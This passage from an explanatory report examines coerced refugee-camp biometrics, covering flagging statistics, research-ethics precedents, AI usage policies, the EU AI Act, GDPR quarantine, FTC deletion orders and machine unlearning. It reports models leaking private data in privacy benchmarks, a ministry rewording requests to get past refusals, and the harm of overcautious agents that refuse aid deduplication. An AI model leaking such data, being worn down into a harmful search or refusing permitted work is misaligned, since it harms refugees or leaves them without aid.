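Even a fairly good checklist would flag many datasets by mistake. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 1,000 datasets, of which 50 contain coerced records. A checklist that flags 80 percent of those 50 and 10 percent of the other 950 would flag 40 datasets correctly and 95 by mistake.

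| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not coerced | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30 percent, are right. This happens because datasets without coerced records are so much more common that 10 percent of them outnumber 80 percent of the coerced ones. If *p* is the share of datasets that are coerced, *s* the share of those that the checklist catches, and *w* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

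$$\frac{sp}{sp + w(1-p)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on which collection the developer checks. In a collection of 100 camp registries, half of them coerced, the same checklist would catch 40 of the 50 coerced ones and wrongly flag only 5 others, so nearly 90 percent of its flags would be right. A flag on a camp registry therefore deserves much more weight than a flag on a random set of faces from the internet.

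The developer could make the checklist stricter about what it flags. If it wrongly flagged only 2 percent of harmless datasets but caught only 60 percent of coerced ones, 30 of its 49 flags would be right. But it would miss 20 coerced datasets, twice as many as before. The stricter checklist would be worse if a missed dataset could expose refugees and a mistaken flag takes up an afternoon of a reviewer's time.

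This is why a flag should lead to a review and not an automatic ban. Banning all 135 datasets would remove 95 that people gave freely. Some might come from volunteers in the same countries as the refugees, and developers need such data to test whether their software works there. NIST's 2019 study found that face recognition had particular trouble with darker-skinned women, according to Privacy SOS, so removing their photographs by mistake could make a known problem worse.

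A review can correct most of the mistakes. Suppose reviewers read the documents behind each flag and confirm 36 of the 40 correct flags and 9 of the 95 mistaken ones. Of the 45 confirmed flags, 80 percent would be right. At one day per dataset, this review would take 135 days, compared with 1,000 days to review every dataset.

The best objection to relying on reviews is that a developer could train a model on the data before the review ends. A review protects people only if the developer waits for it to finish. Unflagged datasets can also contain coerced records, as 10 of the 865 do in this example, so the developer should be willing to look again if new evidence turns up.

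### When a flag exposes people

A flag intended to protect refugees can also help someone find them. If a public catalogue marked datasets as "collected from refugees under duress", a hostile government could search for that phrase to decide which databases to steal.

Flags on individual records are more dangerous. If a government merges a camp registry into its population register and keeps the flag beside each name, an official who looks someone up will see that she once depended on aid. That may reveal that she is a refugee or belongs to a persecuted minority. Kenya refused identity cards to citizens because their fingerprints were in a refugee database, and a visible flag could cause similar mistakes elsewhere.

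One remedy is to split the flag in two. The part that travels with the data would contain only the words "review before use" and a reference number. The full history would stay in a separate register, whose operator would check who was asking before showing them anything. The same notice should go on datasets with other problems, such as licence disputes or missing documents. If 200 datasets in a catalogue carried it and only 10 involved duress, an attacker would learn very little from the notice alone.

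This makes the flag less useful to honest developers, who would have to ask for the details and might not bother. The register would also be a target, because it would show where many vulnerable people's records are. It should therefore hold no names or biometrics and describe a camp no more precisely than a reviewer needs. For the invented dataset, the reviewer needs to know that families without a scan would lose food, but probably not which camp they lived in.

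## Whether models and pipelines should refuse such data

A reviewer who confirms that families had to give their fingerprints to get food must still decide how those fingerprints may be used. Refusing all use could harm the families, because an agency might need the fingerprints to correct a mistake that left a family without its ration.

### Reasons to refuse

A company that pays a charity to photograph refugees in return for food shares responsibility for how they are registered. The charge of complicity is weaker against a company that finds the photographs ten years later, because it did not cause anyone to enrol, but profiting from people who could not say no may still be wrong. The charge hardly applies to an aid agency that uses the records to feed the same people.

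Using the data can also do new harm, because each search can expose someone and each copy can leak. This argument holds regardless of who was to blame for the original collection, and even if everyone had enrolled willingly. But its strength depends on the use, since searching for a dissident's face could get her killed, while counting how many records lack a left thumbprint exposes nobody.

Refusal may also discourage further collection. If developers will pay for camp photographs, or offer an agency cheaper software in exchange, the agency has a reason to collect more than it needs and to make it harder for recipients to decline. One developer's refusal won't change this if a competitor takes the data, but a rule that most developers followed could. Such a rule would have less effect on fingerprints that agencies would collect anyway to distribute food.

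### What refusing could cost

The people whose data was taken may need someone to use it. A refugee whose worn fingertips keep failing to scan needs software that can read them. If the system has confused her with a stranger, she needs someone to compare the two records again.

Refusing could also stop aid, depending on how the agency responds. Suppose an AI agent declines to check a list of 10,000 people for duplicates the night before a distribution, and 1 percent of them claim twice. If the agency distributes the food anyway, it loses 100 rations. If it waits for a clean list, 10,000 people go without food. The second outcome is a realistic worry, since WFP halted food aid in Ethiopia and Sana'a over suspected diversion.

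An AI model also has little information about how the data was collected, perhaps only a folder of images, some column names and the user's account. A ministry can delete the revealing columns and claim that everyone consented, while an honest charity can look suspicious because its spreadsheet is messy. Thousands of organisations may use the same model, so a bad rule would repeat the same error in all of them.

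This ignorance is a good reason for a model to ask questions before it acts, but it does little to justify a dangerous search. Once a ministry has a list of names, nobody can take it back, whereas a user can contest a mistaken refusal later.

### What earlier cases decided

Doctors at the Dachau concentration camp put prisoners in tanks of ice water in 1942 and 1943 to learn how people die of cold and how to revive them. Some 80 to 90 of the prisoners died. Kristine Moe's *Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?* (1984) found about 45 later articles that drew on data from Nazi experiments, mostly those on cold. Researchers who wanted to use the results argued that they could save lives and that nobody could ethically repeat the experiments. Robert Berger's *Nazi Science* (1990) removed much of the reason to use them by showing that the Dachau study was badly designed and that its lead doctor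 had probably falsified data.

The US Environmental Protection Agency faced a harder choice in 1988. A draft study of phosgene, a poisonous industrial gas, used data from Nazi tests on prisoners. The data might have helped protect people who lived near factories, but scientists at the agency objected, and its head, Lee Thomas, barred their use.

Surgeons have mostly accepted the use of the Pernkopf atlas, a book of unusually detailed anatomical drawings. Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi, ran the anatomy institute in Vienna. A University of Vienna inquiry found in 1998 that the institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people. The atlas went out of print, but some nerve surgeons still rely on old copies. In 2017 Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, wrote an opinion on Jewish law that permits doctors to use the drawings to save a life, provided they disclose where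 the drawings came from. His opinion became part of a set of recommendations called the Vienna Protocol.

Journals have since had to deal with data from living people. Yves Moreau, an engineer at KU Leuven in Belgium, has spent years asking them to investigate studies of DNA from Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities in China. In 2023 *Forensic Science International: Genetics* retracted a study of 203 Uyghurs and Kazakhs because the researchers had not obtained the necessary ethical approval. In February 2024 *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 papers from China, some of them on minorities, over inconsistencies between the consent documents and the published research. Moreau had raised concerns with that journal nearly three years earlier.

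The journals could retract the papers because the researchers could not properly document consent. They did not have to prove that the police had threatened any particular donor. A retracted paper usually stays online with a notice attached, and anyone who already has the data can keep using it.

Fingerprints are collected in camps solely to recognise people, and they can be used to find a living person, unlike a drawing of a dead prisoner's nerves or a graph of how fast a body cools. DNA can also identify a person, and even her relatives, so the genetics papers are the closest precedent. They suggest that a developer who wants camp biometrics should have to show that people could refuse, and that refugees should not have to prove that they couldn't.

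The Pernkopf solution works poorly here because disclosing where fingerprints came from doesn't protect the people they belong to, and could even help someone find them. But an agency can often ask refugees for permission, after assuring them that they will get their rations either way, while Pernkopf's victims could not be asked.

### What developers' policies ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from using biometrics, such as facial recognition, to track people without their consent, including by analysing data already collected. It allows analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

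OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, as well as real-time biometric identification in public spaces. They do not mention fingerprint databases, but their broader ban on compiling or monitoring people's sensitive information without authorisation would probably cover many of them.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans the use of biometrics without "legally-required consent". An agency could therefore comply with this ban without asking aid recipients for consent if the law allowed another basis for using their data, as UNHCR's own rules do. A separate ban on tracking people without their consent would still apply.

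All three companies' policies make consent central, but none specifies whether it counts when a person would go hungry if she refused. A ministry could point to a "yes" on a registration form in Bangladesh and claim to have complied. The companies could fix this by adding one sentence to say that agreement does not count if refusing would have left the person without food, shelter or papers.

The policies also require human review of some decisions. Anthropic wants a qualified person to check a model's recommendation before anyone uses it to decide on public assistance or asylum status, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. No such check is needed to grant or continue a benefit in full. Software could therefore add a family to a food list without review but could not remove one. This is sensible because wrongly removing a family does more harm than wrongly adding one.

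Anthropic's rule may have two gaps. It covers "government benefits, assistance, or essential services", which may not include a ration from a UN agency. It also exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgement about the individual, and an agency could argue that removing everyone above a certain match score is such a rule. OpenAI's list is more open-ended, requiring human review of high-stakes actions in areas such as migration and essential government services. Google requires supervision of harmful automated decisions in social welfare.

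Each company can make exceptions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers, OpenAI may approve particular partners, and Google may allow uses whose public benefits outweigh their harms. An aid agency with a good reason to look for duplicates could benefit from an exception. But a ministry could also negotiate one far more easily than refugees could oppose it.

### What the models' guidelines ask of them

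Usage policies bind customers, and AI companies also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out any use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance, which would cover a ministry hunting an ethnic minority. It also ranked OpenAI's own fixed rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

Text inside a file had no authority in that ranking. If a camp registry carried the warning "do not match these records", a model following the ranking was supposed to treat it as information about the data, not as an order. To make the warning binding, a developer would have to put the rule in the application's instructions.

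OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version groups its guidance around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That could help refugees, who appear in the files but rarely type the requests.

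In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A worked example of a difficult case, such as an aid agency's request to clean up a ration list, would be useful.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January and used to help train its Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should do so openly and not secretly do a worse job. An analysis from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that the constitution covers privacy, protection from harm and equal treatment but never uses the term "human rights". The 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude could still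 conclude from the constitution's coverage of harm that it should not help return a refugee to danger, but a direct reference to non-refoulement would leave less to interpretation.

OpenAI argues that public rules matter for fairness because people need to understand how AI treats them and why. A refugee can't question how a model treats her fingerprints unless someone tells her that the model has them.

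### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright and puts stricter duties on others that it classes as high-risk.

| Use | Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV | Ban | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Inferring race, religion or political opinions from individuals' biometrics | Ban | Since February 2, 2025 |
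| Live identification by police in public spaces | Ban, with exceptions | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Identifying people remotely from their biometrics | High-risk | August 2, 2026 in the original Act |
| Identifying people for migration or asylum authorities | High-risk | August 2, 2026 in the original Act |
| Deciding who receives essential public benefits | High-risk | August 2, 2026 in the original Act |

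The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments introduced in November 2025, would delay several of the Act's deadlines, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Under the European Commission's proposal, the duties for the high-risk uses in the table could start as late as December 2, 2027. An organisation should check the amended text before relying on the extra time.

None of the bans in the table depends on whether people could refuse to enrol. A company could avoid the ban on scraping by getting its photographs from a camp registry instead of the internet. The ban on inferring race or religion is more useful, because it would prohibit sorting those photographs by supposed ethnicity. Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

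The high-risk rules permit a use but attach duties to it, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Suppliers must also examine where their training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. A supplier that trained on camp photographs would have to record that people gave them to register for food. That record would make it harder to lose track of the photographs' origin, though the duty does not forbid training on them.

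Ordinary deduplication may be high-risk under the Act, depending on how it is done and for whom. The Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement. A check at the registration desk may fall outside that definition, because a woman who puts her finger on a scanner is actively involved. A later search through stored prints probably falls inside it. One-to-one verification is exempt. The separate entry for migration covers identification by public authorities or on their behalf.

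The EU AI Act gives refugees weaker protection in migration and asylum systems, and its reach outside the EU is limited. Two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for migration and asylum. AI systems already in the EU's large migration databases, such as the Eurodac fingerprint system for asylum seekers, have until the end of 2030 to comply. The Act can apply to a European charity that uses AI in Bangladesh, but probably not to a European company that only sells its system there.

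### Tests of how models treat personal data

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the term "contextual integrity" for the idea that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a nurse but not with her employer. Several recent tests measure whether AI models follow these norms.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 personal details each, then set tasks for which only some of those details were appropriate to reveal. Models inappropriately revealed up to 69 percent of the details. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.1 percent on one task, but it rose to 9.6 percent over 40 tasks and to 25.1 percent when the researchers ran the same prompts five times.

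*MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) put AI agents into 200 group tasks, such as negotiations, in which private information was relevant to the outcome. Even when explicitly told not to reveal this information, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1 percent of it and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7 percent. Training can reduce inappropriate disclosures. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) did so with about 700 artificial examples, and the improvement carried over to a separate privacy test.

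These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better. The tests measure only what a model reveals in text, so a model that withholds a diagnosis might still compare every face in a folder when a user asks. None of the tests involves fingerprints, faces or aid recipients, and apparently no published test measures how models treat humanitarian biometrics.

A test of whether models refuse such data would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could give an agent the same matching task twice, once with a notice in the folder saying that families without a scan would lose food, and once with contracts from paid volunteers. They would count how often the agent went ahead without asking in the first case and how often it refused in the second. They would need both counts because a model that refused everything would look perfect on the first. The biometrics could be synthetic,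 so nobody's real fingerprints would be at risk.

### Model or operator

The operator is the organisation that deploys a model and gives it standing instructions. An aid agency acting as operator usually knows far more than the model about the camp, the food supply and what staff told people. It can also read documents the model has never seen, and it can answer to donors and auditors for its choice. These are good reasons to leave most decisions to the operator.

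The operator may itself want to misuse the data. A ministry with a list of people to send back will not judge impartially whether their consent was valid. A developer who has already paid for a dataset has an incentive to believe the supplier's account of it.

A model's refusal is not a complete safeguard either. Suppose a model correctly refuses a dangerous search 95 percent of the time. If a ministry rewords the request 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

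$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A model that processes one conversation at a time can't detect repeated attempts or suspend the account, so the company that runs it should do both. The ministry could also buy ordinary matching software instead of using a general AI model.

A reasonable rule is for the model to refuse on its own authority when the likely harm is serious, hard to reverse and clear from the request. In less clear cases, it should ask where the data came from, pass on any warning, and let the operator decide within the developer's policies. If the operator stands to gain from the data at the expense of the people it was taken from, someone independent should decide.

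### Four requests

The best response depends on the request as well as the data. The table shows what each response would probably mean if people had to enrol to receive food.

| Request | Refuse | Quarantine | Flag | Use under conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency wants to remove duplicates from a ration list | Some people claim twice, or the agency delays food | The list stays unchecked during the review | Staff see the warning, but people may still lose food by mistake | Staff check each match before changing a ration |
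| A ministry wants to match camp fingerprints to a return list | The ministry gets no help with the search | The search waits, but a later decision could allow it | The ministry can ignore the warning | Only an individual check that a refugee requests |
| A developer wants to train face recognition on registration photos | The developer has to find other photos | Nobody trains on the photos until a review ends | The warning may disappear during training | Only photos of people who freely agree to this use |
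| A refugee wants her own record | She cannot see or correct it | She has to wait | Staff know to handle the record carefully | She gets it after proving who she is |

The agency's request is the strongest case for conditional use. At one false match per million comparisons, checking a list of 10,000 people for duplicates would produce about 50 false alerts. If 100 people had enrolled twice, a third of the 150 alerts would concern people who had done nothing wrong. An AI agent that deleted one record from each flagged pair would cut off food aid to some of them.

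If staff spent 20 minutes on each alert, they could check all 150 in 50 hours. Everyone should keep receiving food during the checks. The agency should run the comparison on its own computers, use the results only for the ration list, and keep a way for people to register without biometrics. Before comparing fingerprints, it should try names and household details, which may find most of the duplicates.

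The agency should decide whether to check for double claims, because it is responsible for the food and can judge how serious they are. The model should mention any warning attached to the data and list possible duplicates for staff. If the agency tells the model to remove people automatically, it should decline that step and still provide the list. Refusing the whole task would do little for people whose fingerprints the agency already has, and could easily leave them without a meal.

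An AI system should refuse the ministry's request, whatever the operator's instructions. Suppose the ministry wants to search for 5,000 people on a return list among the fingerprints of 100,000 camp residents. That takes 500 million comparisons, which would produce about 500 false matches at the same error rate. Using all ten fingers could remove nearly all of those errors, but it would make the search more dangerous for the people it correctly found, some of whom may have hidden their names because they feared being sent back.

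The records can help refugees prove their right to return, as UNHCR argued in Bangladesh and the ministry could argue here, but this does not require searching the whole camp's records. A refugee who has decided to go home can ask UNHCR to confirm her own record and give her a document, and she can stop the process if conditions change.

When a model refuses to search fingerprints that the ministry has uploaded, the company that runs the model should also quarantine them by blocking access, so that another agent can't carry out the search later. Refusal has some practical value even though other software exists, because an AI agent could do much of the tedious work of turning images of thumbprints, like those Bangladesh gave Myanmar, into a searchable database.

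The developer who wants registration photos should first quarantine them until they have been reviewed, because removing a photo's influence after training is much harder than waiting. The developer may have a good purpose, such as helping a system recognise more aid recipients. If training on camp photos cut the system's failure rate from 1.66 to 1 percent, 66 fewer people in a distribution for 10,000 would need a second scan. But photos of paid volunteers from the same region could provide much of that benefit, and police who have nothing to do with aid could also use the finished model.

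A reviewer could release the photos of people who agreed after the agency went back to them, explained the new use and assured them that declining would not affect their aid. The agency should report how many declined, since unanimous agreement would be suspicious. People the agency can no longer find have not agreed, so their photos should stay out of the training data.

The developer should not decide alone whether to use the data, because it profits from using it. An independent body that includes refugees would be better placed to decide. An AI coding assistant has a smaller role. If it is writing a general training program and never sees the photos, it has no reason to refuse. But if it opens a folder with ration card numbers beside the faces, it should stop before training and ask where the data came from.

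Refusing the refugee's own request because she had no choice at enrolment would deny her a choice again. She may need the record to correct a false match or prove when she arrived. In Kenya, citizens who had enrolled as refugees needed to find out what the database held about them. An AI assistant doesn't need to process her fingerprints to help her write to the agency, explain which details to include or translate the reply.

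Someone else, such as a violent husband or an official from her home country, could pretend to be her and request the record to learn where she lives. The agency should therefore confirm her identity before releasing it. If she still has her card, staff can compare her fingerprint with that one record. If she has lost it, they may have to search the whole database, which also uses other people's templates. She should be able to choose to answer questions about her family and registration instead of giving a fingerprint.

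An assistant should not search a leaked copy of the database for her, even if she uploads her own photograph. It can't be sure the face belongs to the person asking, and the search would run through everyone else's records. It should direct her to the agency, where the choice to look for her record is hers and staff only check that she is who she claims to be.

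## Quarantine, deletion and removing data from trained models

Suppose the university that holds faces and fingerprints from 12,000 camp residents learns that families had to enrol to get food, and decides to quarantine the data until a review ends. By then its staff have probably copied the files and computed templates from them, and they may have trained a model. Locking the original folder would leave the copies, the templates and any model in use.

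### How to quarantine a dataset

The university should first stop new uses of the records, because each further search or training run creates more to track down. Staff need to switch off every account and program that can read them, including AI agents. They should keep the access logs, which show who has already used the records.

Next they need to list every copy: images, templates, backups, files on laptops, the merged dataset of 100,000 people and any model trained on it. The list should name outside recipients, such as the host government, and the university should ask them to stop using the data too. They may refuse, but the reviewers need to know which copies the university cannot control.

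Staff should then encrypt one complete copy and destroy the unencrypted ones. It is safer to split the key among several people, because if one person holds it, an attacker has to threaten only that person. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. In its simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. If the key is 42 and the line rises by 7 at each step, three holders could get the heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 49, 56 and 63. Any two of them can draw the line and find 42. One holder alone cannot, because a line through her point could have any slope.

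With a curve instead of a line, the university can require three of five holders to combine their shares. If each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of losing a share to an attacker over ten years, the attacker has less than a 1 percent chance of getting three, compared with 10 percent for a single key. The holders should work for different organisations in different countries, because one police raid could otherwise capture several shares.

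The university must also name who will decide what happens to the data and set a deadline for the decision. Six months would be reasonable, since that is how long the ICRC allows itself to assess a biometric system it has taken over. If the deadline passes without a decision, the data should stay locked, because releasing it automatically would reward stalling and deleting it automatically could destroy a record that someone needs. The university should also have to explain the delay publicly.

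It should tell the people affected if it can do that safely. A text message about camp fingerprints could expose a woman if a soldier searches her phone. A notice at food distribution points would not single anyone out, but it would miss people who have left the camp.

### Restriction and erasure under the GDPR

The closest legal model for quarantine is the GDPR's Article 18, *Right to restriction of processing*. A person can demand restriction while the holder checks data she says are inaccurate, or while it considers her objection to their use. She can also demand it if the processing was unlawful but she doesn't want the data erased, or if the holder no longer needs the data but she needs them for a legal claim. Restriction suits a refugee who objects to how an agency took her fingerprints but may need her record to prove where she came from.

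During a restriction, the holder may store the data. It may use the data in other ways only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important public interests, according to Fieldfisher's *Article 18*, which reproduces the UK version of the rule. The holder must tell the person before it lifts the restriction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)* that even deletion will usually need the person's permission. This helps prevent an organisation from deleting a dataset because it is embarrassing.

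A quarantine for coerced data should go further than Article 18 of the GDPR. It should apply without a request, since few camp residents will know that a university has their photographs. It should also leave out the public interest exception, which a ministry would readily cite when looking for people to deport. The GDPR defines restriction as marking stored data to limit their future use, and Thomas Helbing's *Restriction of Processing (Article 4(3) GDPR)* notes that this definition does not prescribe any technology. A program that ignores the mark can still read the file, so the quarantine should also block access to the data.

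Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, for example if the holder processed their data unlawfully, or if they withdraw consent and the holder has no other legal ground. Article 19 generally requires the holder to tell everyone who received the data about the erasure. An agency may have had a legal ground other than consent for enrolling people under duress, but the university needs its own ground for training a face recognition model. The agency's need to distribute food does not give the university that ground.

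UNHCR and WFP have legal immunity, so neither article gives a refugee much of a claim against them. Both articles do bind a European university or company that receives a copy and lacks this immunity.

### What to keep and what to delete

A registration record may be the only proof a stateless person has of where she lived, as UNHCR argued about the Rohingya. Records can also reunite families. If a child arrives alone, staff may be able to find his mother through a list of relatives from an earlier registration. People who still depend on aid need some record that they qualify for it.

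Records can also be evidence of abuses. Registration dates might show that a whole village fled in the same week. Notices and consent forms can show how an agency treated the people it enrolled, so an agency accused of coercion should not be free to delete them on its own.

However, anyone who keeps records can lose them or have to hand them over. If the risk of a leak or seizure were 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent over ten years and 40 percent over 25. The 2 percent rate is hypothetical, but the raids on UN offices in Yemen show that legal immunity does not stop armed men from removing equipment. Officials also find new uses for existing databases, as Bangladesh's Election Commission did.

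Once a hostile government has a copy of the data, deleting the original can even do harm. If UNHCR erased its records of the Rohingya, the refugees would lose a version of their history that Myanmar cannot alter.

Most reasons for keeping a record apply more to its text than to its biometrics, so an agency can treat the two differently.

| Part of the record | Main reason to keep it | What the agency could keep instead |
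|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and iris scans | Checking who collects aid | Nothing, if recipients carry their own template on a card |
| Photographs | Finding missing relatives | Only photographs of people whom someone is looking for |
| Names, relatives and place of origin | Proof of origin and family tracing | A sealed archive, with a signed copy for each family |
| Notices, consent forms and access logs | Evidence of how staff treated people | The same documents, without names where possible |

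One good argument for keeping fingerprints too is that a refugee who loses her papers again could use a fingerprint to prove which record is hers. She should be able to choose that, knowing that someone might steal the database. If the agency can no longer reach someone, it should probably delete their biometrics when the aid programme ends and keep the record of origin under seal.

### When a quarantine fails

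An armed group that seizes an encrypted server cannot read it without the key. The quarantine fails if the group also captures enough of the people who hold shares of the key, or finds an unencrypted copy. In Afghanistan, captured scanners still had profiles stored on them after engineers had reportedly wiped the central AABIS database. If enough key shares are kept abroad, local staff cannot unlock the data even under threat, though this may not protect the staff themselves.

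A quarantine can also fail without any violence. The organisation might run out of money and stop maintaining the system, or a new director might approve a use that the old one would have refused. The data would be harder to misuse if key holders outside the organisation had to agree to any release except one to the person in the record.

As a last resort, the holders can destroy their shares. If three of the five do so, nobody can rebuild the key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including backups in a building that has already been captured. If they do this by mistake, thousands of families could lose their proof of origin. The holders should agree in advance which events would justify it, and families should get their signed copies long before any such event.

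### Models built on unlawfully processed data

Encrypting a photograph does not change a model that has already trained on it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed such models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion says that a regulator can fine the developer, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that part cannot be erased, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The measure must be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. The regulator can also order erasure without a request, which matters for people who do not know that a developer has their data.

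Whether later uses of a model are lawful depends partly on whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. If the model is not anonymous, a regulator must decide case by case whether the original breach of data protection law makes later use unlawful too. Before a second company deploys the model, it should check where the training data came from, including whether they came from a data breach. A company offered a face recognition model trained on camp photographs should therefore check how the photographs were obtained, even if someone else collected them.

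If the model is anonymous, the EDPB says that the GDPR does not apply to operating it, and that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of later processing. A developer could exploit this by training on camp photographs unlawfully, showing that nobody can extract a face from the weights, and continuing to use the model. But regulators can still penalise the original training, and the GDPR still covers the new faces that the model processes. The EDPB also says that a developer must do more than assert that a model is anonymous.

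The opinion suggests that developers who rely on legitimate interests could wait a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights. This fits well with quarantine, but the wait would help camp residents only if someone told them about the planned training.

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology.

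The settlement, which the FTC (2021) finalized that May, required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the templates of users who had not expressly consented, and any face recognition model developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as the World Privacy Forum reports. Earlier settlements had let companies keep such models. A company that can keep the model loses little by deleting the photos, because it has already got what it wanted from them.

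The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its system produced thousands of false matches. In 2023, the FTC proposed an order that would make the company delete its images and any algorithms developed from them, and also tell third parties to do the same.

A newer case shows that deletion can take more than a decade. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to the face recognition company Clarifai. Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had settled with OkCupid a few weeks earlier and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai said it had not shared the data with third parties. The Next Web's *Clarifai says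 it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody knows whether the models still exist elsewhere through licences or derived versions.

These cases are encouraging precedents for deleting models trained on coerced data, but they may not directly help refugees. Everalbum misled its own users and Rite Aid harmed its own customers. A camp resident in Bangladesh who never dealt with the developer would be harder to fit into either kind of case.

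### What it means for a model to unlearn

Deleting a whole model is drastic if only 12 percent of its training data came from a camp. Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) defined unlearning as successful if it can produce the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without the data from the start. The definition includes probabilities because training involves chance, such as the order of the photographs, so the same data can produce many slightly different models.

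Under this definition, a regulator cannot confirm that a developer has removed the camp photographs just by looking at the model's weights. Retraining on the same data may produce different weights, and models trained on different data may turn out identical, so the regulator needs to inspect the training records.

The simplest method is to retrain from scratch without the photographs, which is expensive for a large model but may be practical for a small one. The university could probably do this without much difficulty, using only the 88,000 volunteers' data, if its model is as small as the one Stragapede and colleagues tested.

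A retrained model generally computes different templates from the same face, so anyone who uses it to match people has to recompute everyone's template. That requires either the original photographs, which a careful agency might have deleted, or a new scan of every recipient.

### Retraining only part of a model

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method that takes less computation than full retraining, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data into shards and trains one small model on each. The system combines the models' votes to make a prediction. If someone asks the developer to remove her photograph, the developer has to retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

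Slicing reduces retraining time further. The developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the model's weights before adding each one. If the photograph is in the eighth slice, retraining can start from the weights saved before that slice was added.

Most of the saving disappears as more people ask to leave. If *N* is the number of photographs, *S* the number of shards and *K* the number of photographs to remove in one batch, and the removals fall randomly across the shards, the developer can expect to retrain on this many photographs:

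$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right)-K$$

The university's merged dataset might have 100,000 photographs, one per person, in 20 shards of 5,000.

| People removed | Photographs to retrain on | Share of the cost of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,999 | 5% |
| 10 | 40,116 | 40% |
| 60 | 95,333 | 95% |
| All 12,000 camp residents | 88,000 | 100% |

SISA therefore works much better for a few scattered deletion requests than for removing a whole camp's photographs. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data of people who are likely to ask for deletion. The university could have put the camp photographs in three shards of their own, then dropped those three models without retraining anything. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that such grouping could make a model's predictions less fair. Grouping also doesn't justify training on coerced data before a review, but it would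 be useful for photographs that people agreed to share and may later want to withdraw.

Splitting the data can reduce accuracy, because each small model is trained on so little of it. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple dataset of shopping records, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced such losses.

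SISA is an old method, though *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still builds on it. It also fits face recognition awkwardly, because a face recognition model produces a template rather than a label, such as "cat", that small models can vote on. Twenty models would produce 20 templates for each person, and the developer would have to combine 20 similarity scores.

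### Adjusting the weights instead

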